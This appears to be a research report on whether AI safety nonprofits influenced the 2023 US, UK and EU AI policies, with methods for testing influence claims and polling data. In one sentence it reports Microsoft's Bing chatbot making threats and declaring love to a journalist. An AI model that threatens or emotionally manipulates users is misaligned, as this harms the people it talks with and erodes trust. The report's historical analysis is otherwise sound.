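# How far AI safety nonprofits caused the AI policies of 2023

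## The four policies of 2023 and the groups said to have shaped them

Between July and December 2023, governments in North America and Europe produced four policies on advanced AI. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies and then issued an executive order. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. EU negotiators then agreed on rules for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. All four policies dealt at least partly with dangers from the most capable models themselves, whereas earlier proposals had mostly concerned particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing.

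People have since disagreed about what caused the AI policies of 2023. Some point to a small set of AI safety nonprofits, whose staff had warned for years that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Both admirers and critics of these nonprofits assign them much of the responsibility. Others point to the companies that build the models, the public alarm after ChatGPT, or officials carrying out their own plans.

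### The four policies

On 21 July 2023 President Biden gathered seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises. In the two most relevant to advanced AI, the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts and including for biological and cyber risks, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Other promises concern watermarks, bias and privacy. No law required companies to join, and the fact sheet sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial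 Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, did have legal force, but mostly over the federal government. An executive order is a president's instruction to agencies, and a later president can withdraw it. This one was withdrawn on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Section 4.2 extended the order to private companies. It told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents powers over industry, to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report to the government. They had to disclose their training plans, their measures to protect model weights, and the results of red-team tests, which deliberately look for flaws. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the duty applied above a compute threshold of 10^26 training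 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order's definition of a dual-use model covers systems that could evade human control by deception, automate cyberattacks, or help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Safety researchers had warned about the loss of human control for years, which is one reason why people debating their influence on the order often focus on section 4.

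The Bletchley Declaration followed on 1 November, at a summit the British government hosted. China and the United States both signed it. The signatories "resolve" and "affirm" but take on no binding duties. Unusually for a diplomatic text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through misuse or through problems in controlling them and aligning them with human intent. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop risk-based policies at home, and meet again in 2024.

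The EU deal came last. *Artificial intelligence act* (Council of the EU, 2023) announced on 9 December that, after three days of talks, negotiators for the European Parliament and for the Council, which represents the member governments, had reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act. This was the only one of the four policies on its way to becoming a statute, with fines for companies that break it, as the law firm Orrick (2023) noted. It was not yet binding in December. *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act* (Kroet, 2024) reported that member states approved the technical details only in February 2024 and that lawmakers still had to sign off. The main provision on advanced AI is a stricter regime for "high-impact" foundation models. According to another law firm, Hogan Lovells, this regime was a compromise, after Germany, France and Italy had opposed the Parliament's approach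 in November. The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models".

All four texts cover much besides catastrophic risk. Biden's order is more than 100 pages long, according to Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), and much of the order is about civil rights, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Someone who credits safety nonprofits with "the executive order" almost certainly doesn't mean its passages on labor unions. They might mean that without the nonprofits there would have been no order, that it would have come later, or that a few paragraphs of section 4 would read differently. Those are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

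### Four rival explanations

The strongest claims about the nonprofits' influence come from both their supporters and their critics. In October, Lazzaro (2023), summarizing a Politico investigation for Fortune, wrote that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senator Ted Cruz went further in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), crediting the RAND Corporation, a think tank with money from the same foundation, with an "outsized role" in drafting Biden's order. Among supporters, GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* describes "extensive advice" to British policymakers, including memos, and staff on secondment to the ministry responsible for AI. None of these sources is disinterested. Cruz was attacking the order and relied largely on press reports, while GovAI is a charity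 that depends on grants and so has reason to look influential.

A second explanation is that the policies were shaped mainly by the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (in 2023, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic). In *After the Summit*, Hawes and Hall (2023) thought it "reasonable to suspect" that large technology companies had strongly influenced Bletchley's focus on long-term risks, since such companies had been known to play down the present harms of AI and to head off rules against them. This argument rests on motive, and they identify no particular intervention. The labs certainly had access to officials. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House then held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request, according to the July fact sheet.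 The labs also approved of some of the results. Anthropic welcomed new work for the federal standards agency as being in line with its "previous calls". But we would expect much the same access and approval if officials had decided on the policies first and then asked the companies to go along.

Public attention to AI also grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AI was a subject for front pages and heads of government. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes ChatGPT's arrival as "galvanising concerns" that Britain's light-touch approach might not be enough. All three authors wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the nonprofits in question, so they had no obvious reason to favour this account over one that gave their own organisation a central role. The Centre's director, Ben Garfinkel, similarly wrote in its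 2023 annual report that policymakers had "quite abruptly, awakened" to the stakes and felt pressure to act, but did not know what to do, and that concrete proposals were scarce. If this is right, the pressure to act came largely from elsewhere, and the nonprofits' opportunity was to supply proposals.

The last explanation is that officials were already moving toward these policies. The White House fact sheet of July 2023 refers to the earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and to an executive order then in development. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a House of Lords committee suggested in 2018 that Britain host a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019.

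These precedents explain fairly well why there was a summit and an AI Act, but rather poorly why parts of each dealt with the most capable models. The Lords committee had wanted a summit on the *ethical* deployment of AI, and considered the technology's real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models.

The four policies may have different explanations, and a single policy may have more than one. For example, public alarm could have made a prime minister want a summit while a think tank wrote the briefing on what to discuss there. The groups also overlap. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was a major early investor in Anthropic, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported.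 Former GovAI staff and fellows have gone on to work at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, and a nonprofit board still controlled it in 2023. This report treats it as a frontier lab because it built and sold frontier models.

### The main nonprofits

Five organisations come up again and again in these arguments.

- The Future of Life Institute campaigns and makes grants. Its mission, as given in Purdue University's *Future of Life Institute*, is to steer transformative technologies away from "extreme, large-scale risks". It has offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington. The Future of Life Institute draws its budget from an endowment that the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave in 2021, and accepts no donations from AI companies. It published the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training the largest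 models.
- The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does technical research and trains researchers. It is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of the leading labs signed.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, produces policy research and trains people for policy jobs. Allan Dafoe founded it at Oxford in 2018, and it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Open Philanthropy is its largest funder, and gave it $3 million in May 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)*.
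- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank, set up in 2020, that works on extreme risks in general. Its largest known backer up to 2022 was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with over $2.8 million by the EA Forum's tally. Its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, spent much of 2023 advising British officials, and told TIME that the coming summit should get beyond "pinky promises from companies" of the kind the White House had secured.
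- Open Philanthropy is a funder. It paid for much of the field, including several bodies whose main business lay elsewhere, and treats "potential risks from advanced AI" as one of its focus areas. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

These groups differ in method and sometimes in opinion. Whittlestone, who had worked mostly on extreme risks, told TIME that attention to such risks had almost gone too far, at the expense of harms such as inequality and disinformation. The groups also write with outsiders. In August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) advised the British government on AI risk in a joint paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and a security research center at the Alan Turing Institute, which the government had helped to set up. If an official took up an idea from that paper, it would be hard to say which institution deserved the credit.

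### Who counts as a safety nonprofit

RAND is the hardest case and the most important one. It was founded in 1948 and studies national security, health, education and other subjects, according to Improve the News Foundation's *RAND Corporation*. Its general purpose is to improve policy and decision-making. In 2023, though, it took two large gifts from Open Philanthropy, both for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. The first was $5.5 million in April, which Matheny put toward a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the second, $10.5 million, under risks from advanced AI. Together they make up the $16 million in Cruz's letter. The second gift is dated October 2023, the month Biden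 signed the order, so it probably paid for little of whatever drafting RAND did.

University centers raise a similar problem. Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which works on technology and national security. The Washington Examiner reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding. Matheny and a colleague, Ben Buchanan, went from CSET to the Biden White House. Critics count this as influence by Open Philanthropy. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and the newspaper noted that donors often support people who already agree with them.

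The Center for Humane Technology is hard to classify as an AI safety nonprofit. Its founders warned loudly about AI in 2023, but it was known for campaigning against the design of social media, and most of its work had been about that.

A wide definition of "safety nonprofit" would cover all of these groups, since it would include any nonprofit that received money from a safety funder or joined in the warnings. A narrow definition would include only organisations that state reducing catastrophic AI risk as one of their own purposes. If Cruz is right about RAND, then under the wide definition a safety nonprofit helped write the most important AI rule in the executive order. Under the narrow one, the rule was written with the help of a 75-year-old think tank with long-standing ties to the government, and safety nonprofits contributed only by giving that think tank some money. The choice of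 definition matters much less for Bletchley, because GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the two groups that advised British officials, qualify under both.

The wide definition is seriously flawed because it credits the safety movement with everything that RAND or Georgetown could do through their own standing and expertise, including work they might have done whoever funded them. The narrow definition can give the movement too little credit by overlooking a funder's influence on older institutions.

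From here on, this report uses the narrow definition, with an allowance for that second problem. A safety nonprofit is a non-commercial organisation whose stated purpose includes reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI through research, advocacy, training or grants. All five organisations listed above meet this definition. RAND, CSET and the Center for Humane Technology do not, so the report refers to them by name. But when Open Philanthropy gives RAND a grant, a safety nonprofit is still acting, so RAND's work on the order counts toward the nonprofits' influence to the extent that RAND would have done it differently, or not at all, without the grant.

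## How influence on a policy decision can be tested

Nobody can observe what RAND would have done without Open Philanthropy's grants, or what AI policy in 2023 would have looked like without the nonprofits. Any estimate of the nonprofits' counterfactual influence therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. Political scientists who study lobbying have faced this problem for decades, as have evaluators who assess advocacy grants for foundations. Their methods are imperfect, but they know fairly well how each one can go wrong.

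### Occurrence, timing and content

An actor can influence whether a government adopts a policy (occurrence), when it does so (timing), and what the policy says (content). Suppose a river floods a city and the government promises a flood-defense law by the end of the year. An association of engineers sends the ministry a standard for the height of levees, and the ministry copies it into the bill. Without the engineers, the government would have passed a law on the same date, but it would have required lower levees. The engineers strongly influenced the law's content, but not its occurrence or timing. Crediting them with the law itself would be misleading, even though every levee in the city now follows their standard.

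A good proposal does not seem to be enough to get a law passed. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) compares two American campaigns. Advocacy groups and think tanks worked out the outlines of health care reform well before Congress passed it in 2010, and gave presidential candidates a workable plan. Environmental groups had united behind a "cap and trade" system of tradable permits for carbon emissions. They had support from large businesses and more than a decade of publicity, yet their bill never reached the floor of the Senate. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly "dumb luck". If so, the health policy experts could have had a large influence on what the law said but little control over whether it passed.

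### Three ways to measure influence

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) reviewed how political scientists had tried to measure what lobbying achieves. Some difficulties arise whatever method is used. A group can lobby officials directly, campaign to change public opinion, or help choose who the officials are. Businesses can also have influence without lobbying, because governments worry about where they will invest. A group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. A researcher who sees little lobbying over a bill may conclude that nobody influenced it, when the interested groups had got what they wanted before the bill was published.

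Dür sorts the existing studies into three methods.

The most common method is *process tracing*, in which a researcher reconstructs the steps from a group's actions to the decision and tests rival explanations by looking for the evidence expected if each were true. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large companies, helped bring about the Single European Act in the 1980s. Her evidence was that the group had access to the main decision-makers, that its ideas appeared in their decisions, and that its activity coincided with the revival of European integration.

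Process tracing tends to underestimate influence because much lobbying happens in private. The record nearly always has gaps, and a strict researcher may treat missing evidence of a link as proof that there was no link. Researchers also lack a common standard for what counts as influential. Dür describes a study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills. The fund was never set up, and decisions moved to the international level, as the forum had wanted. The study nevertheless rated the forum as not particularly influential because its influence concerned only "technical questions". Dür thought a group that achieved its aims should count as highly influential. A similar disagreement could easily arise over a compute threshold, a technical detail that also determines which companies a rule covers.

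Another method is to ask insiders which groups have influence. This measures *reputation*, or "attributed influence". It is fairly cheap, and the answers can cover every channel a group might have used. But insiders report perceptions, and the bias depends on who is answering. Groups may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. On European trade policy, campaigning organisations complained that business had all the power, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the campaigners. Teles and Schmitt warn that an advocate's peers may be too harsh if they compete for the same grants and too generous if they are friends. Some officials avoid crediting outsiders when they explain their decisions, according to the Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*. Senator Cruz's letter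 and GovAI's annual report are both evidence of attributed influence.

The last method, *preference attainment*, compares what a group asked for with what it got. Dür had used it himself. He divided the EU's position in the Doha round of trade talks into 19 aspects and checked each against the demands of business. Researchers can detect influence this way even when all the lobbying was secret, because the effects of the lobbying should still show up in the outcome.

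Preference attainment tends to overestimate influence, because a group scores well whenever it wanted something that was going to happen anyway, for example because the public wanted it too or officials had already decided on it. The method is especially weak where rival groups asked for the same thing, since the final text matches all their demands equally well. It can also underestimate influence. A group that wins on 20% of its demands scores low even if those were the only demands it cared about. Groups with extreme positions also do badly on measures of closeness. An organisation that demanded a halt to AI training would score poorly against a set of reporting rules, even if its demand had made those rules look moderate.

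Some studies measure a group's influence by how far officials changed their positions during the lobbying. These studies would miss any influence the group had on who got the government jobs, because officials who agreed with it from the start would not have changed their positions.

Dür mainly suggests combining methods, because process tracing and preference attainment err in opposite directions. If both indicate that the same group had influence, that is fairly good evidence that it did. Dür gives no general rule for cases where they disagree. He also reports that a study of 98 issues in American politics found that a group's financial resources only weakly predicted its success. The size of a foundation's grants is therefore rather weak evidence of its influence without evidence of what the money paid for.

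Evaluators of advocacy often use a more modest method, contribution analysis, which Mayne's *Contribution analysis* (2008) recommended for programs that can't be tested by experiment. On Think Tanks' *Contribution analysis by John Mayne* (2010) quotes his four conditions. There must be a plausible account of how the program was meant to work, the program must have carried out its activities, the expected chain of results must have followed, and the evaluator must have assessed what else could have produced those results. Most well-run nonprofits could probably meet the first three for a policy they had worked on. The fourth is much harder, and a claim of influence that skips it is weak. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, by Kane, Levine and colleagues, advises evaluators of advocacy to write down the rival explanations before they gather evidence.

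Teles and Schmitt doubt that any formal procedure can test whether advocacy influenced a policy. They regard evaluating advocacy as "trained judgment", closer to the work of an intelligence analyst who knows which informants to distrust. A reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review rejected their view and defended more rigorous evaluation. But even an analyst with excellent judgment needs a way to decide how much weight to give a particular document or interview.

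### Four tests for a piece of evidence

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests of a hypothesis, which differ in how much passing strengthens the hypothesis and how much failing weakens it. An invented example of such a hypothesis is that officials writing a new AI rule got its compute threshold from a nonprofit's memo.

| Test | Evidence that would count | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails |
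|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The nonprofit's staff met the officials several times that spring | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | The officials had the memo before they first wrote down the threshold | Still in the running, and rivals somewhat weaker | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | In an email, an official pastes the memo's paragraph into the draft | Confirmed, and rivals much weaker | Somewhat weaker |
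| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting file shows the memo as the only source of the threshold | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated, if the file shows another source |

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but many false hypotheses pass too. For example, many nonprofits may have sent memos in time to influence a decision. A hypothesis that passes a smoking gun test is presumably true, but most true hypotheses don't pass. An official might have read the memo on paper and typed the threshold in by hand, leaving no such evidence of its influence.

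Doubly decisive evidence is rare in social science, but Collier uses the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze" to show how several weaker tests can together be just as decisive. In the story, a racehorse trainer is found dead with a shattered skull. Hoop tests rule out suicide and the main human suspect. That leaves the horse, against which Holmes has mostly straws in the wind, such as a candle and an odd surgical knife in the trainer's possession. He concludes that the trainer went out at night to injure the horse and that it kicked him.

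Holmes can reason by elimination because his list of suspects is complete and only one of them is guilty. Explanations of a policy often don't meet those conditions. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepts political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations need not exclude each other. The pasted email would show where the threshold came from, but a frontier lab might still have persuaded the officials to write a rule in the first place. The email is therefore a smoking gun for influence on the rule's content, but at most a straw in the wind for influence on whether there was a rule at all.

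Background knowledge also affects which test a piece of evidence belongs to. Collier treats the trainer's knife as a smoking gun if such knives are extraordinary, and as a straw in the wind if they are only unusual. Similarly, a phrase that appears in both a memo and a law would be strong evidence of copying if it was odd and nobody else had used it, but very weak evidence if half the field was using it.

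### Putting numbers on the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think the four categories are unnecessary, because evidence always supports a hypothesis to some degree. They would ask how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, and how probable it is if a rival is true. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under A ÷ its probability under B)

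Let A be the hypothesis that the officials took the threshold from the memo, and B that they came up with it themselves. Suppose the two look equally likely at first, so the odds are 1 to 1. One of the officials then thanks the nonprofit in a speech. The probability of such a speech might be 0.6 if A is true. It might be 0.3 if B is true, since officials also thank people out of politeness. The speech is therefore twice as likely under A as under B, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability of A rises from 50% to 67%. Someone who started by giving A a 20% chance would now give it 33%.

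Evidence that fits a hypothesis well may hardly support it if it fits the alternative almost as well. Suppose the nonprofit says in its annual report that it advised the government. That statement might have a probability of 0.95 under A and 0.8 under B, since nonprofits tend to report advice whether or not anyone took it. It would then raise the probability of A from 50% to only 54%. For the same reason, Fairfield and Charman recommend treating testimony as the fact that a particular source made a claim, and then asking how likely that source would have been to make the claim if it were false.

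The rule also shows why a missing document is usually weak evidence against a hypothesis. If researchers would find the telltale email 10% of the time under A and never under B, failing to find it lowers the probability of A only from 50% to about 47%. Rejecting A for that reason would be the mistake that leads process tracers to underestimate influence.

Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, a scale borrowed from acoustics. A ratio of 2, like that of the speech, is about 3 decibels, roughly the smallest change in loudness that people notice. They suggest about 30 decibels for decisive evidence, which is a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Some supposed smoking guns fall far below that. In one textbook example, the evidence has a probability of 0.2 under one hypothesis and 0.05 under the other. That is about 6 decibels, enough to raise the first hypothesis from 50% to 80%.

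Ten pieces of evidence as strong as the speech would total 30 decibels only if each provided new information. Ten newspaper articles repeating the official's thanks would add little, because once the speech has happened, the articles are about as likely under B as under A. This is important for claims about lobbying, since dozens of later articles and letters can repeat a single investigation or interview.

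Fairfield and Charman admit that choosing the probabilities involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They see the numbers mainly as a way to train intuition and to find where two people disagree, for example about how often officials thank outsiders. The method works best when the hypotheses exclude each other, so mixed explanations have to become separate hypotheses, such as "mostly the nonprofits", "both about equally" and "mostly the labs".

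### Overdetermination and shares of credit

All of these methods help establish that a group played a part in a decision, but the group may still have made no difference if another group would have done the same work. A policy is overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so neither had any counterfactual influence on whether calculus came to exist.

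The opposite happens when every participant is necessary. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. The project would not happen if either donor pulled out, so each has a counterfactual influence of 15. These add up to 30, twice the project's benefit. Counterfactual influence therefore cannot be a share of the credit, since shares have to add up to the whole.

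The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides credit for an outcome into shares. Each participant's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time.

Consider an invented policy that passes if officials act and either labs or nonprofits support it. All three groups are in favor, so it passes. They could have joined in six orders:

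| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes the policy pass |
|---|---|
| Officials, labs, nonprofits | Labs |
| Officials, nonprofits, labs | Nonprofits |
| Labs, officials, nonprofits | Officials |
| Labs, nonprofits, officials | Officials |
| Nonprofits, officials, labs | Officials |
| Nonprofits, labs, officials | Officials |

The officials make the difference in four of the six orders, so their share is 2/3. The labs and the nonprofits each get 1/6. These numbers only illustrate the method and are not estimates of influence in 2023.

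In this case, the policy would still pass without the nonprofits, because the labs' support is enough. The nonprofits' counterfactual influence is therefore zero, although their share of the credit is 1/6. The labs' counterfactual influence is also zero. But the policy fails if both groups are removed, so outside support mattered even though the two groups' individual influences add up to zero.

Mayne offers a third verdict in *Making causal claims*. He counts something as a contributory cause if it was a necessary part of a package of factors that together were sufficient. The officials and the nonprofits form such a package, which would not be sufficient without the nonprofits. By this definition, the nonprofits contributed to the policy even though it would have passed without them. An organisation that reports having "contributed" to a law may mean no more than this.

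Shares of credit also depend on how one groups the actors. If the nonprofits in the example were two separate organisations, either of which could supply the needed support, the officials' share would rise to 3/4 and the labs' share would fall to 1/12, even though the labs had done nothing differently. Real policies involve dozens of ministries, companies and charities, with no obvious way to count them, so any exact share would depend largely on the counting method chosen.

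Some people still prefer Shapley shares for deciding what to work on. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay on how charities should cooperate, argues that organisations chasing counterfactual influence will treat their partners as rivals. Its example is the three Western Covid vaccines approved in December 2020, each of which looks almost worthless in hindsight given the other two. A commenter replied that each vaccine was a good bet at the time, because no team knew whether the others would succeed. If one team had been certain that the others would succeed, the commenter argued, it should probably have worked on something else, whatever its Shapley share.

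Counterfactual influence is the right measure for judging whether a policy would have existed without the nonprofits, but the commenter's point about uncertainty applies here too. In the invented case, the labs were certain to support the policy. If they had been only 70% likely to do so, the nonprofits would have raised the policy's chances from 70% to 100%, even if the labs had eventually supported it. Nonprofits that had no influence on whether the policy occurred could still have influenced its timing or content, because the labs might have given their support six months later or only for a weaker text.

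Evidence that nonprofits influenced a policy doesn't show what the policy would have been without them. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the development research institute IIED, says that process tracing can show how and why a cause produced an effect but "cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention". An email may show that an official copied a nonprofit's memo, but not what the official would have copied instead. That requires evidence about the alternatives: what other proposals officials had received, what the labs had already offered, and what the government had been planning before any of these groups contacted it.

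## Public alarm after ChatGPT and the two open letters

AI was a fairly minor political subject when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By June 2023, the heads of the leading labs had met President Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and Sunak had announced a global summit on AI safety. Safety nonprofits organised two of the most prominent events in between, the pause letter of March and the extinction statement of May. If these letters caused the alarm that governments responded to, the nonprofits influenced whether governments acted at all in 2023, but if the alarm was already there, the letters could at most have changed what it was about.

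### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

By early 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. No earlier app had grown so fast, and many of its users had never directly used an advanced AI model, as Ritchie and colleagues point out. In February Microsoft added a similar chatbot to its Bing search engine. Its replies sometimes included threats, and in one long conversation it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him. *2023*, a roundup of the year's news, calls the chatbot "impressive and weird/scary". On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT.

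The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, and reached the press a week later. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter's proposals for policymakers included new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market.

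Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signers, and the institute's page now shows 31,810. The signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur who would soon run his government's AI taskforce. Few people from the leading labs signed. In the British Parliament, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter during a debate on a data protection bill and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. The letter therefore reached at least one legislator, but Collins was arguing for something much milder than a pause, and no government imposed one.

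In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for his research on neural networks, resigned from Google so he could speak more freely about the risks of AI. He said he had some regrets about his life's work. On 16 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and asked for regulation. About a week later, he and two colleagues proposed an international agency for AI similar to the one that monitors nuclear technology.

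The Center for AI Safety released its 22-word statement on 30 May. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared Hinton's Turing Award. Meta's leaders did not sign. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Musk and Wozniak had not signed either, and that some signers came from outside technology, such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben and a former president of Estonia.

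Some politicians signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, including the American congressman Ted Lieu and Audrey Tang, who was then Taiwan's digital minister. Sunak also responded to it publicly. The statement contained no policy proposals. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message", and that he wanted to unite experts who agreed on the danger but might disagree on the remedy.

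### Polls before and after the letters

Americans were worried about AI before either letter. In January 2023, the Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated a 2015 question about AI as a threat to human existence. YouGov (2023) asked a similar question on 3 April, less than two weeks after the date on the pause letter, and asked again the following week with a different lead-in. Reuters/Ipsos asked about the future of civilisation in a May poll reported by Reason.

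| Date | Pollster and number of US adults | Question | Very or somewhat worried, or agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth University Poll, 1,005 | How worried are you that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race"? | 44% |
| 26–30 January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll, 805 | Same question | 55% |
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% |
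| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, 1,000 | Nearly the same, but after questions about extinction in general | 46% |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, 4,415 | Could AI threaten the future of civilisation? | 61% |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov, 1,989 | Same as on 3 April | 43% |

In January, before GPT-4 and the pause letter came out, 60% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or similar products, and a majority were at least somewhat worried about AI as a threat to the human race. The Reuters/Ipsos poll came before the extinction statement, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a 61% figure, apparently from that poll, as a sign of "growing public sentiment". The Center was appealing to public concern that already existed.

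The extinction statement does not seem to have raised worry much further. YouGov's result fell slightly, from 46% in April to 43% in November, despite the statement, a summer of news coverage, and the Bletchley summit. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit with close ties to the safety movement, asked Americans in April and again on 2–3 June, days after the statement, how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. It estimated on the EA Forum that 72% worried little or not at all in April, and put the figure at 68% in June. It also calculated that a random American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random American in April, where 50% would mean no difference.

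The polls are much less informative about the pause letter, because none of these pollsters asked the same question shortly before and shortly after it. The difference between Monmouth's 55% and YouGov's 46% is weak evidence that the letter calmed people down, since Monmouth polled by telephone and YouGov online, and "pose a threat" is a weaker phrase than "cause the end". The letter may have raised worry by several points without any of these polls detecting it.

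### General worry and worry about extinction

The more detailed questions suggest that Americans were less worried about extinction from AI in 2023 than the table appears to show. The table could be read to mean that about half of them feared it, and that the public had come to share the safety nonprofits' concerns.

When Rethink Priorities asked in April for the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% of respondents chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. About 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In June, 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26% disagreed. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Many people evidently thought the risk was small but should still be a priority. Some of those who disagreed with the statement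 didn't dismiss the danger either. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that only 23.4% of them gave the belief that AI would not cause extinction as a reason.

YouGov's April polling also suggests that many answers were not firmly held. AI came fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, well behind nuclear weapons and world war. More people were concerned about AI ending humanity (46%) than about humanity ending from any cause (43%), which makes little sense if they had thought about both questions. The polls also differ on which age groups were most worried. Monmouth found the most concern among people over 55, whereas YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those 65 and older.

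Support for government action was more consistent, and some of it came very early. In a November 2022 Harris poll for the research organization MITRE, 82% of Americans said that AI should be regulated. In a Monmouth poll in January 2023, 55% favored a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and Rethink Priorities found 70% support for a similar idea in April.

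A majority also supported the pause, though its size varied. YouGov found 69% support on 3 April with a question that mentioned the letter and its thousand "technology leaders". A week later, it found 57% support with a bare question, 61% with the original question, and 60% with one that included critics' arguments. Rethink Priorities, whose question described both sides, found 51%. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such polls, warns that Rethink Priorities and some of the other pollsters may have agendas, but Rethink Priorities found less support for the pause than YouGov did.

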